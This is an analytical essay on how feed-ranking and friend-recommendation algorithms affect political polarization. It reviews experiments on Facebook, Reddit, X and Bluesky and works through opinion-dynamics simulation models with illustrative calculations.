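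| Ranker | Change to the feed | Effect on affective polarization index |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moves up posts that show compassion, curiosity or reasoning | Lower, not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Does the same and moves down insults, outrage and attacks on identity | −0.042 SD |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaces political posts with ones that defy party stereotypes | Lower, not significant |
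| Diverse Approval | Replaces political and social posts with ones likely to appeal to both parties | Lower, not significant |
| Add News | Inserts posts from 95 credible, ideologically varied news sources | −0.044 SD |

Diverse Approval is the closest to bridging-based ranking as described above, although it uses a language model's guess about what average Democrats and Republicans would find valuable, not their actual votes. The two Perspective rankers judge the wording of a post and not who approves of it. The ranker that also penalized toxic posts used a simple score:

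score = average of bridging qualities − average of negative qualities

For example, a passionate, well-argued post full of insults might score 0.6 for bridging qualities and 0.5 for negative ones, giving it a net score of 0.1. A duller, polite post that scored 0.4 and 0.05 would have a net score of 0.35 and rank higher. Uprank Bridging alone would put the insulting post first.

The overall falls of 0.027 SD in the index and about 1.5 degrees in the thermometer gap combine all five rankers. Promoting bridging posts had a significant effect only when the ranker also demoted toxic ones, but the two Perspective rankers did not differ significantly from each other, and Add News had the largest estimate without demoting toxic posts. These results therefore do not establish that demoting toxic posts caused most of the overall reduction. The effect of Add News resembles the one Levy found when people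 subscribed to opposing news outlets. Add News did not improve participants' knowledge of the news, so better knowledge seems an unlikely explanation for its effect.

Because participants also cooled toward their own party, they must have warmed to the other by less than 1.5 degrees. Piccardi and colleagues had earlier found a change of 2.1 degrees in ratings of the other party alone. The five rankers therefore had a clearly smaller effect on that measure, although Stray and colleagues call the two results similar.

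### Worse experiences and a few seconds of use

The rankers had no significant effect on support for partisan violence, beliefs about how many others support it, empathy with the other side, well-being or knowledge of the news. Trust in other people in general rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale, which Stray and colleagues take as a sign that participants felt better about people outside their own party.

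Participants reported slightly worse experiences on social media. An index of four questions about the previous two weeks fell by 0.038 SD, a larger change in standard deviations than the reduction in polarization. Most of the decline came from Add News (−0.068 SD) and Challenging Stereotypes (−0.064 SD). Stray and colleagues suggest that bad news upsets people, that posts contradicting their expectations can be unpleasant, and that these rankers may have displaced posts from accounts people valued. The ranker that promoted bridging posts and demoted toxic ones reduced polarization by about as much as Add News, without a significant drop in experience. It looks like the best of the five on these results, though the differences between rankers are uncertain.

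Active time fell by about 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, and rose by about 19 seconds on X. Diverse Approval was an exception and reduced time on X. The increase on X is surprising if X's own ranking already maximizes time spent there. Either X's ranking had a different goal, or it was not very good at maximizing time for people using a desktop computer. A less polarizing feed therefore need not reduce use of a platform much, but the effect depends on the platform and the ranker.

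### How secure is a fall of 0.027 SD?

Many people dropped out. Of the 17,095 who installed the extension, Stray and colleagues analyzed the 9,386 who kept it for at least a week and completed at least one survey. Survey responses fell from 16,823 at signup to 5,700 just before the election and 3,739 in the final survey in January 2025, about 22% of the number who installed the extension. Dropout rates did not differ between the groups, and people who left resembled those who stayed on the traits the researchers checked. This makes it less likely that dropout created the effect, but people who keep an experimental extension for months may respond differently from ordinary users.

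The number of outcomes is a bigger concern. The researchers preregistered ten primary outcomes and found significant effects on three: polarization, user experience and time on the platforms. If there were no real effects and the ten tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 40 percent (1 − 0.95¹⁰), and the chance of three or more would be about 1 percent. Luck is therefore a poor explanation for all three results, but it could still explain one of them.

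The polarization result is the most likely of the three to be due to chance, because Stray and colleagues report it as significant only at the 5 percent level, and a standard correction for ten tests would require 0.5 percent. In its favor, they committed to combining the five rankers before seeing the data, and four of the rankers were designed specifically to reduce polarization. All five estimates also point the same way, but this is weaker evidence than it would be if the rankers didn't share one control group. If the control group became slightly more hostile by chance, all five rankers would appear to work.

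Sixty-two percent of participants were Democrats or leaned Democratic, so the average reflects Democrats' reactions more than Republicans', though random assignment still makes the comparison fair. The experiment on X found no significant difference between the parties, which slightly eases this concern.

The extension also didn't change feeds on phones, where most social media use happens. If someone did half her scrolling on a phone and the effect grew in proportion to exposure, changing both feeds would double the effect to about 3 degrees. Stray and colleagues are probably right that changing only desktop feeds makes their estimate too low, but we don't know by how much, because nobody has measured whether the effect grows in proportion to exposure.

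### Three feeds on Bluesky

Bluesky, a smaller platform that resembles X, lets outside developers supply their own feeds, so researchers can build a whole ranking system instead of editing someone else's. In *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, Brady and colleagues (2026) enrolled 2,000 American users for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election and randomly assigned each to one of three feeds. One was chronological, and another ranked posts by expected engagement, based on their popularity on Bluesky and similarity to posts the user had engaged with before.

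The third feed used a ranking that Brady and colleagues call "diversified extremity". A small number of very active, extreme users write much of the toxic political content on social media, and engagement-based ranking can make them look typical. The new ranking started from the engagement-based feed and adjusted only political posts. It lowered those that were toxic or came from accounts that had posted more than five times in 24 hours, and raised constructive ones. Because Bluesky leans left, the ranking was meant to show a wider range of people on the left, including less extreme ones, rather than to balance left and right.

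In a pilot, the researchers used this formula, where P is the probability that a text classifier assigned:

score = ln(likes) × [0.965 × P(toxic) + 1.02 × P(constructive)] / [P(toxic) + P(constructive)]

A purely toxic post with 100 likes scores 4.61 × 0.965, or 4.44. A purely constructive post with 80 likes scores 4.38 × 1.02, or 4.47, so it ranks just above the toxic one. The formula adjusts rankings only slightly. It reduced the number of toxic posts in the top 250 from about 11 to 7, which matched their share of Bluesky as a whole. The main experiment replaced this formula with a simple weighted sum that also penalized very active accounts.

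The redesigned feed rewarded constructive content but showed slightly less of it than the engagement-based feed did. About a tenth of the posts labeled constructive also expressed moral outrage, which the engagement-based ranking favored, and the very active accounts that the redesign demoted wrote many constructive posts too. Labeling posts was also difficult. The original classifier for language about social groups agreed with human coders only 62 percent of the time, so the researchers replaced it with a language model that agreed 80 percent of the time.

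### Perceived norms moved the wrong way

Brady and colleagues predicted that engagement-based ranking would make toxic politics seem more common and more acceptable than it was, and that the redesigned feed would correct this. Their results contradict most of that prediction. The table shows differences in points on 100-point scales. Asterisks mark statistically significant differences.

| What participants believed | Engagement vs. chronological, before election | Same, after | Redesigned vs. engagement, before election | Same, after |
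|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of posts that are toxic politics | −3.75* | −1.28 | +1.52 | +0.76 |
| Share of posts on moral or political topics | −3.22* | −0.98 | −0.09 | −0.80 |
| How acceptable others find toxic political posts | −5.19* | −4.78* | +3.42* | +3.13 |
| How acceptable they themselves find such posts | −4.15* | −4.05* | +3.93* | +3.66* |

People with the engagement-based feed saw more toxic content but, before the election, believed there was less of it on Bluesky. They also considered it less acceptable, both before and after the election. The redesigned feed made people consider it more acceptable again. Perhaps seeing more abuse turned people against it, but the experiment did not test this. People with all three feeds badly misjudged how common toxic posts were. Before the election, those with the chronological feed overestimated the share by about 33 percentage points,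 and the differences between feeds were small compared with that error.

Participants in the study rated how much each party dislikes the other, which the researchers call perceived animosity, and reported their own partisan animosity on a feeling thermometer and a nine-question scale. A referee warned that about 530 people per group would be too few to detect changes in people's own animosity, and Brady and colleagues made that measure an exploratory outcome.

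In the published review file, a referee summarizes an earlier draft as finding that the chronological feed lowered both perceived animosity and users' own animosity, but gives no effect sizes. Brady and colleagues later corrected their exploratory tests for multiple comparisons and report that their conclusions did not change.

The finding on users' own animosity deserves caution because only 1,475 people, about 490 per group, completed enough of the study. With a single survey, and if thermometer gaps varied as much as they did in 1978, groups of that size would be large enough to reliably detect only differences of at least about 5 degrees, or 0.18 SD. Weekly surveys make smaller effects detectable, but probably not one as small as the 0.027 SD effect in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. Small studies that find a significant effect also tend to overestimate it.

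Opinions on issues such as abortion and gun control did not become more or less extreme in any group, with estimated differences of about a point or less out of 100. According to Northwestern University's *Researchers found that ‘diversifying’ social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026), the redesign reduced toxic content without hurting users' overall experience. Weekly logins did not change significantly.

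### Years of trend and single encounters

The table below converts the measured effects into years of change at the American trend of 0.6 degrees a year. The last row shows the average effect of other attempts to reduce partisan dislike.

| Experiment | Change in thermometer ratings | Years of trend |
|---|---|---|
| X, less hostile content | Other party rated 2.1 degrees warmer | 3.5 |
| X, more hostile content | Other party rated 2.5 degrees colder | 4.1 |
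| Facebook, Reddit and X, five rankers | Gap between parties 1.5 degrees narrower | 2.5 |
| Average depolarization intervention | 5.4 degrees | 9 |

These conversions depend on the choice of trend. Piccardi and colleagues equate their results with 3 and 3.6 years of change, which implies a trend of about 0.7 degrees a year. But they measured only feelings toward the other party, and those ratings fell 22 degrees from 1978 to 2024, or 0.48 a year, according to Good Authority's figures. At that rate, the 2.1-degree change equals 4.4 years. The statistical uncertainty is larger. At 0.6 degrees a year, the interval around the 2.1-degree change runs from three months to almost seven years.

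Converting effects into years also suggests that they accumulate over time. If each week of a less hostile feed added 2 degrees of warmth, six months would add more than 50. The six-month experiment found a smaller change than the experiment on X, which suggests that most of any effect appears early and then levels off, though the treatments were different. The national trend is also a decades-long change in the whole population, while an experiment compares people whose feeds differ at the time of measurement or did until the day before.

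The 5.4-degree average comes from *Why depolarization is hard*, a 2025 meta-analysis by Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood that combined many depolarization experiments. According to Stray and colleagues, most of the interventions were single encounters, and the meta-analysis raised serious doubts about whether their effects last and whether anyone could deliver the interventions to large numbers of people. Describing the average as a reversal of nine years of hostility can therefore mislead, because the effect of a brief encounter may wear off.

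Stray and colleagues argue that their effect, though less than a third as large, is more useful because a platform can change its ranking for all its users at once and keep the change indefinitely. They also think that six months was long enough for users to adjust, since adjustment usually takes about three. Their practical argument is fair. The study didn't test whether the effect would survive a return to the old feed, because the last survey took place while the rankers were still running, but a platform that kept the new ranking wouldn't need it to.

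### Has existing ranking raised hostility?

The experiment on X provides good evidence that ranking can change hostility. Whether X's ranking has raised hostility also depends on how many more hostile posts it shows than an alternative would. Piccardi and colleagues think engagement-based ranking is probably amplifying hostile posts, because political posts attract more engagement than others. But hostile political posts in their data attracted no more engagement than moderate ones, so ranking by engagement would promote hostile posts mainly by promoting political posts in general. On X in 2023, the ranked feed was only slightly more political than the chronological one.

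In Milli and colleagues' comparison of Twitter's two feeds, 46 percent of political tweets in the ranked feed were hostile, compared with 38 percent in the chronological feed. Moving from the ranked feed to the chronological one would therefore cut the hostile share by 17 percent. If a 91 percent cut makes people 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party, as in the results above, and the effect is proportional to the size of the cut, a 17 percent cut would make them roughly 0.4 degrees warmer.

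The estimate is much larger when based on the experiment that added hostile posts. The ranked feed's share of hostile posts was 21 percent higher than the chronological feed's. If 23 percent more hostile posts make people 2.5 degrees colder, 21 percent more would make them about 2.3 degrees colder.

The 2023 experiment by Gauthier and colleagues fits the smaller figure better. When they switched on X's ranking, the upper end of the interval for partisanship and affective polarization was about 0.03 SD, or 0.8 degrees at the 1978 spread. The experiment could easily have missed an effect of 0.4 degrees, but probably not one of 2.3 degrees. The calculation is crude, since the studies defined hostility differently and Gauthier's measure included partisanship. But it explains how removing nearly all hostile posts could have a measurable effect even though switching on the whole ranking had none.

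The Bluesky experiment comes closer to testing the effect of ranking itself, because it compared an engagement-based feed with a chronological one and asked about animosity. Its result, as the referee summarizes it, supports the claim that ranking raises hostility. Northwestern University presents the study as evidence about major platforms' engagement-based algorithms, but the researchers wrote their own algorithm for it. The algorithm's effects depend on choices that a large platform might make differently, such as how many posts to include from outside a user's network. In the Bluesky feeds, the toxic share of those posts peaked at 15.8 percent, compared with 10.0 percent for posts from accounts the user followed.

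Bluesky's default feed is also chronological, so the engagement-based feed was probably the first ranked feed many participants had used on that platform. Participants in the 2020 Facebook experiment, by contrast, had long been used to ranking.

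## How recommending friends of friends can split a network

The feed experiments changed what people saw from their existing network, whereas a link recommender changes the network itself. Any effect on opinion would build up as people gain and lose many friends over time, which makes it hard to observe in a few weeks. Much of the argument about link recommendation therefore relies on simulations.

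The best-known simulation is by Santos, Lelkes and Levin (2021), in *Link recommendation algorithms and dynamics of polarization in online social networks*. Its recommender favors connecting people who already share many friends, and friends influence each other's opinions. The network formed tight communities whose opinions diverged, even when opinions did not affect who became friends.

Santos and colleagues describe "inadvertent echo chambers," which can form without people seeking out those who agree with them, the explanation most earlier models gave for such splits. Suppose a user has ten friends, eight of whom belong to one circle and know each other. The recommender suggests the strangers who share the most friends with her, and they are probably in that circle too. When she befriends one of them, the newcomer and the other eight gain her as a shared friend, which makes further suggestions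 inside the circle more likely. If she loses an old friend each time she gains a new one, her two outside friends will eventually go, and the recommender will rarely suggest replacements from outside the circle. People in the circle then influence mostly each other. Their opinions may drift one way by chance while another circle's drift the other way, with few ties left between the circles to bring their opinions closer again.

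In a plain-language account published by the University of Amsterdam, the researchers say that current recommenders probably favor people with many friends in common, and that changing these recommenders slightly could considerably affect polarization. They also invite tests of more complex recommenders.

Contact with the other side does not always bring opinions closer. In the experiment by Bail and colleagues, Republicans who followed a bot that retweeted liberals became more conservative. Santos and colleagues therefore also simulated networks in which some people move toward the opinions of out-group contacts and others move away from them. Connecting people with few friends in common still made opinions more moderate. This result presumably depends on the proportion of each type, since more contact could only drive the groups further apart if everyone moved away.

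### From shared friends to a suggestion

*Combining opinion and structural similarity in link recommendations to counter extreme polarization* (Dantas Franco, Couto, Santos and a fourth author, 2026) extended this model to recommenders that also match people by opinion. Meta, X and LinkedIn mention common interests as well as shared connections when they publicly explain their suggestions, so the extended model is closer to how platforms describe their recommenders.

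At each time step, every user in turn receives one suggestion, accepts it, and drops one existing friend at random. The total number of ties therefore never changes. The researchers justify this by limited attention: people can add friends indefinitely but keep up with only a few. The chance that user i is matched with user j is

P(i,j) = ρ H(i,j) + (1 − ρ) S(i,j)

Here S is structural similarity and H is opinion similarity. Each is j's share of the total across everyone who is not yet i's friend, so the values of S add up to 1, as do those of H. The mixing weight ρ (rho) runs from 0, where only shared friends matter, to 1, where only opinions do. Suppose j has 10 percent of the total opinion similarity and 50 percent of the total structural similarity. With ρ at 0.25, the chance that i is matched with j is 0.25 × 0.10 + 0.75 × 0.50, or 40 percent. With ρ at 0.75, it is 20 percent.

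Structural similarity depends on nᵢⱼ, the number of friends that i and j share:

S(i,j) = [nᵢⱼ(1 − 2ε) + ε]^η / Σₘ [nᵢₘ(1 − 2ε) + ε]^η

The sum in the denominator runs over every user m who is not yet a friend of i. The small noise term ε (epsilon) gives even users who share no friends with i a chance of being suggested. The exponent η (eta) sets how strongly the recommender responds to shared friends.

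If one candidate shares four friends with the user and another shares one, their chances of being chosen, ignoring noise, are in the ratio 4^η to 1. When η is 0, the ratio is 1:1 and shared friends make no difference. When η is 1, the ratio is 4:1, and when η is 2, it is 16:1. If these were the only two candidates, the one with four shared friends would be chosen 50, 80 and 94 percent of the time, respectively.

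The exponent affects complete strangers even more. Suppose a user has 90 candidates, 20 who share one friend with her and 70 who share none, and ε is 0.01.

| η | Odds of four shared friends against one | Chance that the suggestion is a complete stranger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1:1 | 78% |
| 0.5 | 2:1 | 26% |
| 1 | 4:1 | 3% |
| 2 | 16:1 | 0.04% |

So at η = 2, ties to distant parts of the network almost stop forming, while at η = 0.5 they remain common.

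Opinion similarity has the same form, with the distance between two opinions in place of the number of shared friends:

H(i,j) = [|xᵢ − xⱼ|(1 − 2ε) + ε]^(−β) / Σₘ [|xᵢ − xₘ|(1 − 2ε) + ε]^(−β)

Each x is a user's opinion on a single topic, and the vertical bars mean the size of the difference between two opinions. The exponent β (beta) sets how strongly that difference affects the choice, as η does for shared friends. Its minus sign makes candidates with closer opinions more likely to be chosen. A candidate whose opinion is 1 unit away is four times as likely to be chosen as one who is 4 units away when β is 1, and 256 times as likely when β is 4.

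People in the model accept every suggestion and form friendships in no other way. The recommender therefore stands for everything that brings people together, including their own preferences. The simulations can compare one recommender with another, or with random suggestions, but not with people finding friends on their own.

### How friends change an opinion

Once everyone has had a turn at changing friends, all opinions change at the same time:

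xᵢ(t+1) = γ xᵢ(t) + K Σⱼ (Aᵢⱼ / kᵢ) tanh(α xⱼ(t))

The time step is t. Aᵢⱼ is 1 if i and j are friends and 0 if they aren't, and kᵢ is the number of friends i has, so the sum is an average over i's friends. An opinion's sign shows which side of the issue it is on, and its absolute value shows how strong it is. γ (gamma) is the fraction of an opinion that remains after one step without any influence, and K is the strength of social influence. The main simulations use γ = 0.99, K = 0.1 and α = 0.3.

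Tanh is an S-shaped curve that is close to its input for small inputs and levels off at 1 and −1 for large ones, which limits any one friend's influence. At α = 0.3, a friend with an opinion of 2 contributes tanh(0.6), or 0.54, to the sum before averaging. A friend at 10 contributes 0.995, and a friend at 20 contributes hardly any more.

The rule comes from Baumann, Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues' *Modeling echo chambers and polarization dynamics in social networks* (2019). They interpret α (alpha) as how controversial the topic is, because at a high α even people with mild opinions strongly influence their friends. In their model, friends on opposite sides draw closer, while friends on the same side make each other more extreme. For example, a user at 2 whose friends are all at 2 moves to 0.99 × 2 + 0.1 × 0.54, or about 2.03. If half of her friends were at −2 instead, her friends' influences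 would cancel out and she would drop to 1.98.

This reinforcement can't strengthen opinions indefinitely, because they also fade by 1 percent per step. The two effects balance at a magnitude of at most K/(1 − γ), which is 10. A population that agrees completely settles near this limit, at about 9.95 or −9.95. Consensus in this model therefore usually means that everyone holds the same extreme opinion.

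Baumann and colleagues compared their version with Twitter debates about gun control, abortion and Obamacare. In both, the most active users had the most extreme leanings, and users' leanings resembled those of the accounts around them. This match makes the rule a reasonable starting point, but other rules could produce the same patterns, and the comparison did not test whether friends change each other's opinions this way.

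### How many ties must cross between groups?

The opinion rule gives a rough estimate of how isolated two groups must be for their disagreement to last. The calculation below is an illustration, not a published result. Suppose two groups are the same size, with everyone in one at opinion x and everyone in the other at −x. A share q of each user's ties crosses to the other group, and nobody changes friends.

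For a user in the positive group, the average influence of friends is

(1 − q) tanh(αx) + q tanh(−αx) = (1 − 2q) tanh(αx)

because tanh(−αx) is −tanh(αx). The split stays where it is if each user's next opinion equals the present one:

x = γx + K(1 − 2q) tanh(αx)

Moving γx to the left, dividing by 1 − γ and putting in the numbers gives

x = 10(1 − 2q) tanh(0.3x)

One solution is always x = 0, where nobody has an opinion. A split requires a second, nonzero solution. When x is small, tanh(0.3x) is close to 0.3x, so the right-hand side is about 3(1 − 2q)x. The right-hand side flattens as x grows, so it can equal x again only if it rises faster than x at first. This requires 3(1 − 2q) > 1, which means q < 1/3.

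A split can exist without being able to last. Suppose some event pushes everyone's opinion up by a small amount d, so that the groups are at x + d and −x + d. The slope of tanh(αx) is α(1 − tanh²(αx)), and it is the same at x and −x. One step later, the shift in both groups is

d × [γ + Kα(1 − tanh²(αx))] = d × [0.99 + 0.03(1 − tanh²(0.3x))]

If the bracket is below 1, the shift fades and the groups return to where they were, but if it is above 1, the shift grows until both groups end up on the same side. The bracket is below 1 when tanh²(0.3x) exceeds 2/3, so tanh(0.3x) exceeds 0.816 and x exceeds 3.82. At that boundary, the steady-split equation gives 3.82 = 10(1 − 2q) × 0.816, so 1 − 2q = 0.468 and q is about 0.27. With fewer crossing ties, opinions are further apart and the split is more stable.

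| Share of ties that cross (q) | Opinions in the two groups | A shared shift of 1 becomes, one step later |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 7.86 and −7.86 | 0.991 |
| 0.20 | 5.60 and −5.60 | 0.994 |
| 0.30 | 2.63 and −2.63 | 1.007 |
| 0.40 | No split | n/a |

For someone with ten friends, disagreement lasts if two of them are in the other group but gradually gives way to consensus if three are. These thresholds depend heavily on the topic, though. If α were 0.15 instead of 0.3, then by the same algebra a split would be possible only when q was below 1/6.

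Dantas Franco and colleagues write that with their parameter values, any connected network with fixed or randomly rewired ties reaches consensus, so any polarization in their simulations must come from the recommender. This is too strong for fixed networks, because a network with q fixed at 0.1 is connected and can stay split indefinitely. The claim is reasonable for well-mixed networks without existing communities, and random rewiring would soon break up the two groups, since about half of all new ties would cross between them. But the exception matters for real platforms, where communities existed before recommenders did.

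Chance can also end a split that would be permanent according to the algebra. In simulations by Baumann and colleagues, a polarized population eventually ended up all on one side when people had only a moderate preference for others like themselves. The time this took grew at least exponentially with the strength of that preference, until it was too long to simulate.

### Two large camps or many small pieces

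Dantas Franco and colleagues first gave η and β the same value and ran 50 simulations for each combination of that value and ρ. When both exponents were low, the recommender behaved much like a random one, and the population was equally likely to reach consensus on either extreme. At every value of ρ, strong enough similarity produced polarization. Either kind of matching can therefore split opinions in this model, which supports the original finding by Santos and colleagues.

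The two kinds of matching gave different sorts of split:

| | Recommendations mostly by opinion (ρ above 0.5) | Recommendations mostly by shared friends (ρ below 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity strength at which polarization appears | Around 1, with a sudden change | Above 1 |
| Polarization once it appears | Highest | Lower |
| Network | About two separate pieces | Many separate pieces |
| Size of the camps | Roughly equal | One large majority and many small opposing communities |
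| Average opinion | Close to neutral | Leaning to one side |

At equal strength, matching by opinion broke up the network sooner than matching by shared friends and pushed opinions further apart. Matching by shared friends allowed more similarity before the network broke up, but then split it into more pieces. The number of pieces was highest when opinion played no part.

Recommending by structural similarity leaves many small pieces because it matches people who share friends, which reinforces each existing circle of friends. Two circles with the same opinion can lose touch as easily as two that disagree. A recommender that matches by opinion sorts people into only two sides, and it will connect a user to anyone on her own side, however distant. *How Recommendation Algorithms Shape Social Networks* (Veider, Jäger and Tang, 2026) also found that friend-of-friend suggestions left many small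 pieces, in a model where people copy a friend's yes-or-no opinion.

In their supplement, Dantas Franco and colleagues report similar patterns with a population of 300 instead of 100, and with noise of 0.01, 0.001 or 0.0001. With noise of 0.1, the results changed substantially because suggestions became more random. Real platforms have far more than 300 users, and all the simulations concern one topic. Users with several interests might keep friends in one circle through politics and in another through football, which would make complete separation less likely.

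### Why a few friends of friends can help

Dantas Franco and colleagues' results differ most from the 2021 paper's when the recommender matches strongly by opinion. With β fixed at 4, they found that giving some weight to shared friends (η below 1) kept the network in one piece and made opinions less extreme. Weighting shared friends can thus help hold a network together when the weight is small, even though a large weight splits it.

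Part of the explanation is arithmetic. Suppose two groups are the same size and 25 percent of each person's ties are to the other group. A friend of a friend is in the user's own group if both ties stay within a group or both cross. The chance of that is 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25, or 62.5 percent, so 37.5 percent of friends of friends are in the other group. That share is higher than the 25 percent among existing friends but lower than the 50 percent expected among people picked at random.

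In *On the Effect of Triadic Closure on Network Segregation*, Abebe, Immorlica and colleagues (2022) proved a more general version of this. Triadic closure is the formation of a tie between two people who share a friend. They showed that in large random networks where ties are more likely within groups than between them, closing a randomly chosen triangle always increases the share of ties that cross groups, although adding a tie between two random strangers would increase it more. Their intuition is that people who share a friend but haven't become friends may well be in different groups, because similar people would probably have connected already. Closing triangles can also integrate a network more than adding ties that favor similar people, provided that the network isn't already too segregated.

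Asikainen, Iñiguez and colleagues (2018), in *Cumulative effects of triadic closure and homophily in social networks*, seem to conclude the opposite, that triadic closure amplifies segregation. They agree on the arithmetic, but they also assume that people prefer to accept candidates like themselves. In the example, 62.5 percent of friends of friends are in the user's own group, compared with 50 percent for random meetings. The preference applies to a pool that already leans toward the user's own group, and each round of choices makes the next pool lean further. Without the preference, triadic closure alone could not maintain the segregation unless the groups were already completely separate.

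The effect of recommending friends of friends thus depends on what those suggestions replace. If a recommender would otherwise suggest only people who agree with the user, almost none of its suggestions would connect different groups, so including even a moderate number of friends of friends adds some that do.

How strongly the recommender favors shared friends also matters. At η = 1, it closes a random triangle, so a candidate with four shared friends is four times as likely to be suggested as a candidate with one. Suppose 11 percent of ties cross between two equal groups. By the arithmetic above, a typical candidate from the user's own group then shares about four times as many friends with her as a typical candidate from the other group. If every candidate were typical, the share of suggestions that cross would be 50 percent at η = 0, 20 percent at η = 1 and 6 percent at η = 2. The first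 two shares are above the existing 11 percent, so they add crossing ties to the network, while the last is below it and removes them. This rough calculation fits the simulations, in which recommenders that relied mostly on shared friends kept the network together until η was above 1. It also fits a simplified analysis in the supplement by Dantas Franco and colleagues, where crossing ties disappeared whenever the structural exponent exceeded 1.

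However, weak matching by shared friends is not very different from random suggestion. In the simulations, opinions were most moderate when η was below 0.4. At η = 0.4, someone with four shared friends is only 1.7 times as likely to be suggested as someone with one. When the weight on opinion, ρ, was above 0.65, opinions were most moderate with a negative η, so the recommender favored people with fewer shared friends. The researchers acknowledge that useful suggestions based on shared friends do not always reduce extremism. Much of the benefit may come from suggesting people outside the user's circle, with shared friends contributing little. This would be consistent with Santos and colleagues' 2021 finding that connecting structurally dissimilar people moderated opinions.

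The two-group calculation can again provide an illustrative test of this idea. With η set to 0, the part of the recommender meant for shared friends chooses at random, and I assume that the part that matches by opinion always suggests someone in the user's own group. Half of the random suggestions link the two groups, so the share of new ties between groups is (1 − ρ)/2. Because users drop old friends at random, q eventually settles at the same value. The split is stable against a common drift when q is below about 0.27, which requires ρ to be above about 0.47. The groups would then settle at 4.3 and −4.3 when ρ is 0.5, at 7.3 and −7.3 when it is 0.75, and near the limit of 10 in opposite directions when it is 1. When ρ is below about 0.47, everyone moves to the same extreme.

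Dantas Franco and colleagues found nearly the same sequence in their simulations: consensus when ρ was below 0.5, the least extreme opinions when it was between 0.5 and 0.75, and increasing extremism and separation above 0.75. A recommender with no information about shared friends reproduces the pattern. The researchers give a practical reason to use shared friends anyway, which is that a platform is unlikely to adopt random suggestions because users would find them useless. But the model assumes that users accept every suggestion, so it can't show how many crossing ties a platform would gain from suggestions people might want.

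Users in the model also drop friends regardless of opinion. *Local Edge Dynamics and Opinion Polarization* (Bhalla, Lechowicz and Musco, 2021) used a model with a different influence rule and found that friend-of-friend suggestions led to high polarization only when users were also more likely to drop people they disagreed with.

### What the model measures

Dantas Franco and colleagues define polarization as the standard deviation of all users' opinions. They separately measure radicalization, the average strength of opinions regardless of side. If everyone within a group agrees, their supplement gives the polarization of two groups as

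polarization = (μ₊ − μ₋) × √(n₊n₋) / N

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the opinions of the two groups, n₊ and n₋ are their sizes, and N is the whole population. Take 100 people with opinions of 8 and −8. If the groups have 50 members each, polarization is 16 × 50 / 100, or 8. If one group has 90 members and the other has 10, it is 16 × 30 / 100, or 4.8. Radicalization is 8 in both cases. Part of the lower polarization under matching by shared friends therefore comes from having one dominant camp, and does not mean that the two sides are closer together.

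The measure also gives its best score to a population in which everyone holds the same extreme opinion. In the two-group illustration, moving ρ from 0.4 to 0.5 raises polarization from 0 to 4.3 and lowers radicalization from 9.95 to 4.3. The lower value of ρ is therefore better for consensus but worse for moderation.

Neither measure records how people feel about each other. Santos and colleagues began from the observation that supporters of political parties increasingly dislike and avoid the other side, but their model tracks opinion polarization. A user at 8 has no feelings toward a user at −8, and when she loses her last friend on the other side, it is because the model selected that tie at random. Converting the results into degrees on a feeling thermometer would require another rule for how disagreement or separation turns into dislike. We can't assume such a rule, because switching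 on the ranked feed on X in 2023 shifted users' opinions without a detectable change in affective polarization.

Adding dislike to a model can reverse the effect of separation. *How out-group animosity can shape partisan divisions* describes simulations in which people are drawn to what their own group does and put off by what the other group does. When most ties stayed within groups, about 90 percent of both groups eventually adopted the same position. When slightly more ties crossed between groups than would be expected by chance, one group largely adopted the position and the other largely rejected it, even though attraction to the in-group was stronger than aversion to the out-group. The modelers fixed the strength of that aversion in advance, however, so the simulations can't show whether the network changes how much the groups dislike each other.

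## Why models of recommendation and polarization disagree

Much of the disagreement among published models comes from their different assumptions about what happens when one person reads another's opinion. In the structural-similarity model, friends who agree make each other more extreme, so a recommender that cuts people off from those they disagree with drives opinions apart. Under a different assumption, the same recommender can have no effect or even keep opinions from diverging.

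### One pair of users under three rules

Suppose Maya and Leo read each other's posts and have opinions about a carbon tax, on a scale from 0 (complete opposition) to 1 (complete support). Maya is at 0.2 and Leo is at 0.8.

Under averaging, Maya and Leo each move toward the other's view. If both go halfway, they meet at 0.5. Under bounded confidence, people are influenced only by views close to their own. If Maya and Leo tolerate a difference of up to 0.35, neither moves, because they are 0.6 apart. Under repulsion, people move toward nearby views and away from distant ones.

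*Polarization on Social Media* (Keijzer, Mäs and Flache, 2024) combines averaging and repulsion in one formula:

new opinion = old opinion + a × (1 − c × distance) × (other opinion − old opinion)

Here a is how persuasive the post is, and c is how quickly its influence weakens with distance. When c is 0, people average their opinions. When c is above 1, influence turns negative beyond a distance of 1/c. With a = 0.5 and c = 2, that distance is 0.5. Maya and Leo are 0.6 apart, so Maya's opinion changes by 0.5 × (1 − 1.2) × 0.6, or −0.06. She moves to 0.14 and Leo moves to 0.86. A second exchange moves them to the ends of the scale.

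Suppose an algorithm hides Maya's and Leo's posts from each other. In an averaging model, this prevents them from reaching agreement. In a bounded confidence model, it changes nothing for this pair. In a repulsion model, it stops them from moving further apart.

Evidence about which rule people follow is mixed. According to *Control over Recommendation Algorithms in Heterogeneous Modular Systems with Dynamic Opinions* (Gezha and Kozitsin, 2026), laboratory experiments typically find that people's opinions move closer together, while observational studies of online networks support bounded confidence and repulsion. The experiment by Bail and colleagues, in which Republicans became more conservative after following a liberal bot, also fits repulsion.

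### Bounded confidence with a biased choice of partners

In *Algorithmic bias amplifies opinion fragmentation and polarization*, Sîrbu, Pedreschi and colleagues (2019) added personalization to a bounded-confidence model. They simulated 500 people whose opinions started evenly spread between 0 and 1. At each step two people meet, and if their opinions are close enough, both adopt the average. As in the opinion-matching recommender of Dantas Franco and colleagues, people are more likely to meet those with similar opinions, and an exponent, here called b, sets the strength of this bias. When b is 0, all partners are equally likely, and when b is 1.6, someone 0.1 away is almost six times as likely to be chosen as someone 0.3 away.

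People in the middle can bring Maya and Leo closer together even though the two ignore each other. If Maya meets a moderate at 0.5, both move to 0.35. If Leo meets another moderate at 0.5, both move to 0.65. Maya and Leo are then only 0.3 apart, so they can influence each other. A biased algorithm makes these meetings with moderates rarer, and people may settle into separate groups before anyone connects them.

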